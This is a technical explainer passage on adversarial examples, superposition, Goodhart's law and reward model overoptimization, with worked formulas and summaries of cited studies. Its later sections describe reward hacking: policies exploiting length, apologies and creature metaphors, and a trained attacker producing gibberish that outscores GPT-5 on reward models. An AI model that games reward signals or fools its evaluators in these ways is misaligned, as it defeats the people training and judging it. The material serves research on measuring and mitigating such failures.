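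The rate for switching latents off provides little evidence about false activations, because it corresponds to missing a concept that is present. Not all of the successful activations are clearly false, either. In one example, changing "Google shares bounce up 18 in trading debut" to "Google shares estate up 18 in trading debut" raised a latent's activation rank from 9,715th to 9th. The same latent was the third most active for a headline about owners seeking a ballpark deal. If it tracks property deals, "estate" is a fairly good reason for it to respond. The researchers assumed that changing one token changes the meaning only slightly, and they did not separately check whether each latent's concept was present.

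A control experiment is consistent with the arithmetic of aligned and random changes. Another language model replaced one word of each text with a synonym, 50 times per text. These edits changed about 30% of the most active latents but never switched any of the selected latents on or off, although search could.

To check whether the attacks changed the language model's own activations, Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the hidden state, to detect one broad property of each text, such as whether it was harmful or had positive sentiment. After the attacks, the probes missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before, and in several cases no more often. The researchers conclude that the attacks did not substantially alter the model's representations. However, they did not measure how far the activations moved, and the probe results support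 only the narrower claim that the broad property was still readable. A sparse autoencoder's only input is the hidden state, so when an attack switches on a latent, the hidden state must have moved in a direction that activates it. The experiment does not show whether that change would have affected the language model's output.

### The apple labelled "iPod"

Searches often end in static or odd tokens, so it is hard to say what the network mistook for what. A failure of CLIP found in 2021 is easier to understand. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in CLIP that respond to a concept in several forms. According to OpenAI's account of the work, one neuron responds to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider", and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Another responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and putting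 dollar signs on a picture of a dog made CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. In the best-known example, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, CLIP recognized an apple with a handwritten note saying "iPod" as an iPod.

The error came from a sensible learned association, since a picture containing the word "iPod" often does show an iPod. The attack needs no gradient or access to the weights, and OpenAI notes that pen and paper are enough. A robot that used CLIP to look for diamonds might therefore accept a pebble beside a card reading "diamond", and the robot could put the card there itself.

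It is reasonable to defend CLIP as a description of images, because the word "iPod" really is in the picture and a choice between "apple" and "iPod" has no option for an apple with a label on it. That defence doesn't apply to a goal feature, which has to combine the object and the label into one number.

### Patterns that are real but fragile

There are several competing explanations for why trained networks respond so strongly to changes that people can't see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the networks have learned patterns that do predict the label. For an image x, let the label y be 1 if it shows a diamond and −1 otherwise. A feature f is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. A useful feature is non-robust if that average is no longer positive when an adversary makes the worst small change to each image. For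 example, polishing might leave a faint texture on diamonds that no engineer has noticed. Training only for accuracy rewards a network for using this texture, and a small change to the pixels can add it to a picture of a pebble.

Their main experiment tested whether a network can learn from such patterns alone. They took a photograph of, say, a dog, altered it imperceptibly until a standard network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They did this for a whole training set and trained a new network on the result. The labels look wrong to a person, but the new network performed well on ordinary test photographs. It could have learned this only from the alterations, so they must have contained patterns that also appear in photographs of real cats.

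Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With randomly chosen false labels, the new network got 62.0% of ordinary test images right, where guessing would get 10%. In a harder version, all images in a class got the same false label, so the visible content was consistently associated with the wrong answer. The network still got 33.4% of test images right. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), research groups that had doubted the original result also replicated it.

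Similar patterns seem to be common outside everyday photographs, according to *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026). They can also mislead a network without any search over inputs. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which standard networks do worse than adversarially trained ones, and attributes the errors to non-robust features.

Ilyas and colleagues allowed that there could be other causes, and Crawford and colleagues measured how often these occur. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights and tested each successful attack on them. If the copies responded as though the image had changed class, the attack had manipulated a pattern in the data. If they hardly responded, it had exploited a flaw specific to the original network. With changes of at most 1/255 per pixel, 64.3% of successful attacks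 changed the copies' output by less than a tenth of the normal difference between the two classes. With changes of up to 8/255, only 0.2% did. Checking a result with a second encoder trained on the same data should therefore catch many of the smallest alterations but few of the larger ones.

### Features that share neurons

A second explanation is about how networks store what they learn. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in its activity and letting the directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. If feature i has activation aᵢ and direction vᵢ, reading off the goal feature j gives

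aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over every other feature i.

Interference is the total that other active features add to a feature's reading because they overlap with it. Suppose the diamond feature overlaps with 100 others by 0.05 each. An ordinary photograph might activate three of them at 0.2, which adds 0.03 to the reading. A search can find an input that activates all 100 at 0.2, which adds 1.0. As in the earlier calculation with 10,000 pixels, many small contributions add up to a large one.

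In the small networks of *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed, although the paper makes only tentative claims about real networks. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended these experiments using networks that pass 100 features through 20 units. Vulnerability generally rose when they changed the data so that the networks represented more features, apart from a dip at one arrangement. Training the networks to resist attacks reduced the number of features they represented.

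In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) predicted attacks on a small linear network. They derived the most damaging change to the input from the overlaps between feature directions, then ran a gradient search that didn't use their formula. The two results agreed closely, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and random directions give 0. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, so that no directions had to overlap, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

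The evidence from realistic networks is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues forced image classifiers to pass everything through a narrow layer before the final step. When that layer had 2 dimensions for 10 classes, the overlaps predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With 10 dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. Interference in earlier layers may explain some of these successes, but they claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary. Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in the image classifier ResNet18, but they found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed its activity more accurately after adversarial training, which they take as a sign of less superposition.

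The two explanations can both be true, because Ilyas and colleagues describe what the network learned from the data and the work on superposition describes how the network stored what it learned. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the same feature could be robust or fragile depending on which other directions it overlaps with.

### Too little data

An older suspicion was that networks simply overfit, learning patterns that occur by chance in a limited training set. The relabelling experiment is strong evidence that this isn't the whole explanation, because such patterns would not have helped a new network classify fresh photographs. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) shows that the problem can also arise without any data, in networks with random weights.

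CLIP is a test of what a very large training set can do. Salvatore and colleagues ran their search many times from different noise and measured how many directions the accepted images varied in. Photographs of one kind of scene vary substantially in about 20 directions. The images that CLIP accepted as, for example, "a photo of a bedroom" varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 possible directions, and they looked like noise. Replacing the description with a meaningless string of letters gave about the same number. The method inflates these figures somewhat, because each search starts from its own noise and stops as soon as it succeeds, so the results keep much of that noise. But they could keep so much of it only if there were an accepted image near almost every starting point.

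CLIP differs from ordinary classifiers in its training objective as well as its data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of scale. Li and colleagues found similar trends in language models with 2 billion and 9 billion weights, but that is a narrow range. Still, neither result suggests that scale alone will fix the problem.

### Training on the results of the search

Adversarial training puts the search inside the training process. In place of the usual average loss, it minimizes

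E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where L is the loss of a network with weights θ, and the maximum is over every allowed change δ.

When Goodfellow and colleagues trained on the results of their one-step attack, the error rate under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained on random changes of the same size, it stayed between 86% and 90%. Unlike changes found by search, random changes barely move the features, so a network learns little from resisting them.

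Crawford and colleagues measured the accuracy of more recent networks on CIFAR-10 under a stronger attack of 100 steps:

| Largest change per pixel | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 87.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 83.2% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 61.6% |
| 16/255 | 0.7% | 14.2% |

The improvement is large when the allowed change is small, but it comes with a drop of about six percentage points in ordinary accuracy. Gorton and Lewis would expect such a drop, since a network that packs in fewer features has less capacity. The protection also runs out as the allowed change grows. This is a serious limitation for a goal feature, because a robot searching for a high score isn't limited to inputs within 8/255 of a training photograph.

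Sharpness-aware minimization, which takes less compute, trains a network to tolerate small changes to its weights instead of its inputs. Crawford and colleagues found that it removed many of the blind spots specific to one network. Accuracy at 1/255 rose from 66.5% to 79.1%, but at 5/255 it was 0.7% with or without the method.

Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks with different degrees of robustness. The more robust a network was, the fewer directions its accepted images varied in, and the further a search had to travel from random noise to reach an accepted image. Even in the most robust networks, accepted images varied in about 250 directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of the same classes. Most searches still ended in noise, but for a few classes, searches on the most robust networks produced recognizable horses, dogs and deer. This is progress, because nothing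 in the search itself favours images that make sense to people.

None of this would teach the robot about glass. As Goodfellow and colleagues point out, adversarial training copies each photograph's label to altered versions of it. It doesn't add laboratory results for objects missing from the training data. An encoder exactly as robust as human sight would still accept a well-cut glass bead, because most people would.

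## How selection for high scores favours errors

A goal feature can be right about almost every object and still be wrong about the one that scores highest. Its accuracy is an average over all the objects, but a robot choosing by score takes the object at the top of the ranking. The robot can choose a wrongly scored object just by comparing many candidates and keeping the highest scorer, which engineers call best-of-n sampling, without using gradients or altered pixels.

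Suppose that one candidate in a million is a false activation that outscores every real diamond. The robot draws n candidates at random and ends up with a fake whenever the draw includes at least one, so

Pr(fake) = 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ.

| Candidates examined (n) | Chance that the winner is a fake |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

The encoder is the same in every row. A test on 10,000 random candidates would have a 1% chance of including a fake.

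The calculation depends on the fake outscoring the diamonds. If the score is only 0 or 1, a fake can at most tie with a diamond. If a tenth of the candidates are diamonds, about one accepted object in 100,000 is then a fake, however many candidates the robot examines. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this case with language models that rewrite a program until it passes a set of tests. Some wrong programs pass, and further attempts can't lower the chance that a passing program is wrong, so accuracy has a ceiling. When accepting a wrong program was penalised, the best number of attempts was often below 10.

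### Noise slows progress but does not reverse it

Most errors are less dramatic than a perfect fake. Let U now be a graded quantity, such as the amount of diamond in an object compared with the average object, and let the score be

V = U + X,

where X is an error independent of U. Suppose U and X are both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and an object scores 6. Nothing distinguishes U from X in this set-up, so they must have the same expected value, and they add up to 6. The expected true value is therefore 3.

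If the variances differ, the probability density of U = u given V = v is proportional to

exp(−u²/2σ_U² − (v − u)²/2σ_X²).

This is a normal curve in u, so its mean is at its peak, where u/σ_U² = (v − u)/σ_X². Solving for u gives

E[U | V = v] = v × σ_U² / (σ_U² + σ_X²).

With an error variance of 3, a score of 6 implies a true value of only 1.5. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive a version of this formula and interpret it as a division of selection effort between raising the true value and raising the error, in proportion to their variances.

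The fraction in the formula is always positive, so a higher score always implies a higher expected true value. This kind of noise makes the true value rise more slowly than the score, but it can't make the chosen objects worse. If engineers see the true value fall while the score rises, the fall must have another cause.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this sort of error as the easiest to deal with, since Bayes' rule gives the correction. In the first example, the robot would halve every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged, so it would take the same object but expect less of it. The correction affects the choice only if some scores are noisier than others. An object that scores 6 in poor light, where the error variance is 3, has an expected value of 1.5. The robot should instead choose an object that scores 5 in good light, where the error variance is 1 and the expected value is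 2.5.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function. The normal distribution is not heavy-tailed. Suppose U is still normal, but the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ when x is large. The probability of a true value above 10 is then less than 10⁻²³, while the probability of an error above 10 is one in a thousand, so an object that scores 10 almost certainly has an ordinary true value and a huge error.

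Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. If the error is independent of U and its tail is sufficiently heavier, the expected true value of objects scoring above a threshold approaches the average of all objects as the threshold rises. Selection helps at first and then loses everything it gained, but while the error stays independent of U, the end result is no worse than choosing at random.

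Engineers who train a language model against a reward model usually try to prevent such failures with a KL penalty. The KL divergence between the trained policy π and the starting policy π₀ is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x)),

summed over all possible outputs x. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Training maximizes the average score minus β times this divergence, in the hope that a policy close to its starting point will produce outputs that the reward model can judge.

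The hope fails for heavy tails because making an extreme output slightly less rare adds very little KL divergence. Suppose the starting policy's score exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and a new policy behaves the same way except that its score exceeds t with probability 10/t. The new policy's average score is higher by at least about 10, because a fraction 10/t of its outputs score more than t.

| t | Starting chance of exceeding t | New chance | Rise in average score | KL divergence |
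|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | at least about 10 | 0.15 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | at least about 10 | 0.0003 nats |

As t grows, the KL divergence goes to zero but the rise in the score does not. If the score were normal with variance 1, a divergence of K nats would allow a rise of at most √(2K), so 0.15 nats would allow only 0.55. In the second row, 99.999% of the outputs are the same as before, so the true value need not improve. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies also exist for language models. They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of an unbounded U, weakening the penalty lets the true value grow without limit.

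A low KL divergence is not much reassurance in practice either. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% early in training, while the proxy score rose and the logged KL stayed below 0.01.

One remedy is to limit the score. The robot's diamond score is already limited to 0 or 1, which rules out enormous errors but doesn't prevent glass from scoring 1. Kwa and colleagues point out that a limit can also do harm when the true value is itself heavy-tailed. A capped reward would give a stock-trading agent no incentive to reduce the size of a very large loss.

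Another option is to replace KL with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in probability more heavily. The version of order 2 is log Σ π(x)²/π₀(x). For the two policies in the table it is 11.5 and 18.4 nats, so the more extreme policy now gets the larger penalty instead of the smaller one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence also limits the rise in the score for a broad family of tails, although not for every heavy tail. They tested the idea by training a small language model on scores made heavy-tailed by raising them to powers of up to 10. With higher-order Rényi penalties, the score from a stronger reward model tracked the training score more steadily than with KL.

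Best-of-n sampling partly protects against selecting errors, because it can't make any output more than n times as likely as before. For the tails that Zhang and colleagues consider, the winner's average score grows only as a power of log n, but the winner may still lack the property that the feature tracked.

### Errors that depend on the true value

Real reward models may not have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models. One model's scores looked approximately normal on random tokens, and the scores of the other, Starling 7B-alpha, looked approximately normal on 16,000 texts written by a language model. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for high-scoring token sequences, using a method like the one that uses gradients to suggest replacement tokens. The sequences they found were so improbable as ordinary text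 that producing the best of them 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove it, and a stronger search might have found worse cases.

Yet other experiments with reward models do show declines. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that errors and true values are not independent, and one of their examples shows how little it takes. Let U be normal with variance 1. For objects with U between −1 and 1, the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2. For all other objects, the error is zero. The score is unbiased, since the error averages zero at every level of U. Working out the averages gives:

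| Objects scoring at least | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.34 |

Selection first helps and then hurts. A few excellent objects deserve a score of 3, but ordinary objects with a lucky error are far more common, and they make up 97% of everything that scores 3 or more. (Kwa and colleagues give 0 as the eventual limit for very high thresholds. It is actually 1, because ordinary objects near the top of their range need the least luck. Either way, the true value stays bounded while the score grows without limit.)

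What matters is that the relation between the score and the true value changes along the way. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out what happens when U and X are jointly normal with covariance c. In the notation used here, the expected true value at a high score v is about

v × (σ_U² + c) / (σ_U² + σ_X² + 2c).

With σ_U² = 1, σ_X² = 4 and c = −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25, so a score of 6 implies a true value of −1.5. Because the relation is linear, a score of 1 also implies a negative true value, and the engineers would have noticed this during training. For a feature to pass its tests and then fail at the highest scores, the relation must be nonlinear.

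When the error depends on U, selecting for high scores can be worse than choosing at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where excessive optimization is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong law in which large errors tend to occur where U is small. U is never negative and averages 1, but with one choice of error tail, objects scoring above 100 have an average U of about 0.0001. In this example, U falls faster with rising scores when the error's tail is lighter, so light tails alone do not guarantee safety.

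### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort these failures by what breaks the connection between a measure and a goal.

| Kind | What happens | With diamonds |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for the measure also selects for its error | The top scorer is good, but less good than its score |
| Extremal | Selection reaches cases where the old relation no longer holds | Among the very shiniest objects, most are glass |
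| Causal | Someone changes the measure, or something linked to it, without changing the goal | The robot puts pebbles in jewellery boxes because diamonds usually come in them |
| Adversarial | Another agent responds to the measure for its own ends | A dealer cuts glass to suit the robot's score |

The normal-noise calculation is an example of regressional failure. The fake that appears once in a million candidates is an example of extremal failure, because the score is an excellent guide until selection is strong enough to find such rare cases. Extremal failures can arise because the measure leaves something out, as when the earlier diamond score gave no weight to hardness, or because the world really does behave differently beyond some point.

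Independent heavy-tailed error is harder to classify. Its mechanism is regressional, because selection picks out the error, but the collapse at the highest scores looks extremal. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the kinds often occur together. The distinction is still useful, because engineers can estimate ordinary noise from existing data and correct for it. An extremal failure depends on cases that the data barely covers, and *Embedded Agency* notes that this makes it harder to anticipate.

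### Measuring the rise and fall

Finding where a real curve turns down requires the true values of a very large number of outputs, and human judgements are expensive. Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a large reward model of 6 billion weights and treated its score, the gold score, as the truth. They used this model to compare pairs of answers written by a language model, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 90,000 of the comparisons. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using reinforcement learning in some runs and best-of-n sampling in others, and tracked both scores.

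The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d = √KL, the distance from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the change in the gold score:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α and β are constants that Gao and colleagues estimated for each set-up. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, which is four times the KL of the peak. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at 6.25 nats, with a gain of 1.25, and the gain would be gone at 25 nats. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

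For best-of-n, a formula gives the KL divergence without any measurement. Let q be the fraction of possible outputs that an output beats. It wins if the other n − 1 candidates all score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by nqⁿ⁻¹. The average logarithm of this factor among winners is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This comes to 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. The derivation assumes that scores never tie and that each output has negligible probability. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that in general the formula is an upper bound. For instance, if a model has only two equally likely answers, always choosing the better one gives a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is.

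Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it predicted the gold score well. This makes the formula more convincing than one that only fits existing data. As the proxies got larger, β shrank smoothly, so the gold score declined more slowly. A larger language model started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

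"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the loss of slope in α mainly to regressional effects and most of β to extremal ones, which arise as optimized answers move away from the answers the proxy was trained on. This interpretation of two fitted constants agrees with the earlier calculation, since independent normal noise would not make the gold score fall, but the experiment didn't separate the causes.

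In the reinforcement-learning runs, the KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but produced no measurable improvement in the gold score. The policy followed the same gold curve and stopped sooner, as it would if training were ended early without a penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so the same KL doesn't represent the same optimization pressure in both methods.

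Stopping early gives up any further gains a better proxy would allow. The alternative is to collect new judgements during training and build a new proxy from them. Gao and colleagues calculate that, if the coefficients stay constant and the distances add up, k rounds would add βd log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to ten would add 2.3βd, and going from ten to a hundred would add only the same amount again. For the robot, a round would mean sending its recent winners to the laboratory and retraining on the results, which would finally add glass to the training data.

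*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences between answers, without a separate reward model. The experiments used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights, and GPT-4 judged the resulting summaries. Quality rose and then fell as the KL budget grew, and runs with loose budgets often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. Gao's reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results, but a quadratic in d did about as well, so the evidence for a rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for its exact shape.

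The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a result that this rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods like best-of-n. It can't be inevitable for every kind of error, because there is no fall in the example with normal noise.

The gold-model design also can't measure how far the gold model's scores differ from people's judgments. The gold model is a network too, with false activations of its own, so it might give a high score to an answer that wouldn't satisfy a person.

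### How much a given amount of data can buy

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL budget, the attainable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Their theorem considers a large set of possible responses whose true values are independent and normal, with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses suitable. The gain Δ of any policy over the starting policy then satisfies

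Δ ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The bound combines two limits. First, a policy that stays within K nats of a starting policy that ignores true values can gain at most σ√(2K), the earlier limit for normal scores. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about the rest. At best, the policy picks the most valuable suitable response among those 2M, and the largest of N independent normal values grows only as √(2 log N).

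This growth is very slow. With p = 1, the gain is at most 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, so using 500 times as much data raises the limit by 37%.

The theorem bounds what any policy could attain but doesn't predict what a particular policy will do. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons and a well-built proxy can come within a constant factor of the bound. They advise scaling the budget K with log(pM), because a smaller budget wastes data, while a larger one can't raise the bound and gives errors in the proxy more opportunity to make the result worse.

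To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion weights and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They increased the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, ran best-of-n with various n, and recorded the highest average gold score. R² measures how much of the variation a formula explains, with 1 as a perfect fit. For the smallest proxy it was:

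| Gain grows in line with | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

This clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, but it barely distinguishes √(log M) from log M. When the researchers added realistic noise to the preferences, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. Without noise, √(log M) fitted the two larger proxies significantly better, with R² values of 0.989 and 0.972.

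The fit is somewhat surprising because the theorem treats responses as unrelated. In that model, a robot that learns one diamond is valuable learns nothing about a diamond it hasn't seen. Real reward models generalize, and the theory represents this only through p. The experiment also used gold scores to pick the best n, so it measured the height of the peak. An engineer without gold scores would still have to find the peak.

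### When more capable selection is more dangerous

The worst outcome described so far is a robot that fetches glass, but Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, use a similar model of selection to ask when optimizing a proxy leads to disaster. Their agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The reward is consequentialist, meaning it depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about.

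An agent that knows nothing about what people want is mostly harmless if its policy is arbitrary. A humanoid robot with random weights, for example, falls over and lies there. But an agent that competently maximizes an arbitrary reward may rearrange the world into a state that earns high reward and suits nobody. The threshold V†, below which performance counts as catastrophic, lies between the values of these two cases.

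To do better, the agent needs information about the true reward. Let a be a number slightly above the average value of optimizing the best arbitrary reward, and let p now be the greatest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The proxy must then carry at least

D(V†, a) / p

bits of information about the true reward, where D is the KL divergence, here in bits, between coins that land heads with probabilities V† and a. If V† = 0.5 and a = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. Describing one safe outcome is cheap, but the designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, and so has to cover an enormous number of alternatives.

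The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so nothing learned about one applies to another. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is the theorem's weakest point. They extend the result to clusters of outcomes that share a reward, and argue that the requirement stays large if the outcomes in a cluster are either all attainable or all unattainable. But a cluster as broad as "the lights stay on and the safety limits are untouched" is probably attainable in nearly every environment. If safe outcomes form a few clusters like that, p is close to 1 and the bound drops to a few bits. How much the theorem applies to real systems depends on how well a proxy can generalize from one safe outcome to the next.

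Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' law. Some proxy, combined with some limited amount of optimization pressure, does better than an arbitrary policy no matter how few bits the designer can supply. This holds provided that some of the best arbitrary policies are actually better than others. They control the pressure with a KL penalty that holds the agent near those policies. The result supports stopping early, but the theorem doesn't give a stopping point.

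The diamond engineers might miss the stopping point even if they send winners to the laboratory as they increase n. At n = 1,000, only one winner in a thousand is a fake, so a hundred laboratory tests would normally find none. Those results would not show that most winners will be fakes at n = 1,000,000.

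## Reward models that score language

A reward model for text has the same two parts as the diamond robot's score. A language model, the encoder, turns a prompt x and an answer y into a list of numbers, and a final layer computes one score, R(x, y), from that list. Engineers usually start from an existing language model. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, for instance, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) replaced the layer that predicts the next token with a layer that has a single output.

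It is hard to say what score an answer deserves on an absolute scale, so training uses comparisons. A person or another model sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. If the winner is y₁ and the loser is y₂, the loss for that pair is

−log σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ).

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a judge prefers the first answer with probability σ(d), where d is the first answer's score minus the second's. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, that probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes them toward the right order.

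The loss does not depend on how the model scores text that nobody compared, such as a page of random characters. As with the cross-entropy loss for image classifiers, the gradient shrinks once the score separates the training examples. When the preferred response leads by 5 points, the gradient is under 1% of its maximum, even if the lead comes entirely from length. The labels are also imperfect, and Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between human annotators at 60% to 75%.

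### Readable answers that score too well

Some inputs that falsely activate reward models are ordinary, readable answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists patterns that policies commonly exploit, including long answers, heavy formatting, emojis and certain stock phrases. In one case it describes, a reward model had learned to give inflated scores to answers containing apologies, so the policy kept apologizing until the training run collapsed.

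These patterns probably enter the score because they accompany quality in the training comparisons. A thorough answer is usually longer than a careless one, and an answer that admits a mistake may well beat one that doesn't. This link to quality also makes the patterns hard to remove. When Huang and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, against an ordinary reward model, its answers became 43% longer on average. Its win rate against a reference model, as judged by another language model, rose from 15.8% to 26.0%. After correcting for length, it rose from 15.5% to 21.9%, so length accounted for some but not all of the improvement.

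Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, where a reward signal meant to identify good answers happened to favour metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and the habit spread to other modes through a feedback loop in training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company removed the signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. Training of GPT-5.5 had begun by then, and employees noticed goblins in that model's answers too.

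Goblins are easy to spot once someone looks for them. It is harder to notice when length or politeness has misled the reward model, because a human judge who sees one answer at a time might make the same mistake.

### Meaningless text that scores even better

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found text that fooled reward models but that nobody would mistake for a good response. Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models.

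Reinforcement learning can only reinforce text that a policy sometimes writes, and a language model that writes ordinary sentences almost never writes gibberish. The researchers therefore used a fixed mapping to replace each token the attacking model chose with a different one before the reward model scored the text. One version of the mapping shuffled the vocabulary at random. The other looked up the attacker's token numbers in the reward model's vocabulary, which numbers its tokens differently. They then trained the attacker on 10,000 prompts to raise the score, which was the only information it received from the reward model.

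They tested the result on 100 other prompts, with eight answers to each, and repeated the experiment on a second reward model built from Qwen3-8B. The mean scores were:

| Text | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Gibberish, other vocabulary | +33.64 | +16.86 |
| Gibberish, shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | +14.81 |

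The Llama-based model scored each of the 800 answers from the shuffled version higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attacker's text repeated strings such as "Enumeration" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among scraps of several languages. It scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

The loss determines only differences between scores, so the 26.3-point gap between the means is meaningful, but the fact that one is more than double the other means little. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap implies that a judge would prefer GPT-5's answer only about once in 260 billion comparisons.

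Strange text alone does not explain these scores. Random tokens scored far below GPT-5's answers, and so did the shuffled text before training, with a mean of −18.15. As with images, it took a search to find inputs whose many small effects add up.

The experiment shows that two strong reward models give some gibberish high scores, and that someone who sees only the scores can find it. It doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such gibberish, because Zhang and colleagues switched off the KL penalty and used a substitution meant to move the search out of natural language.

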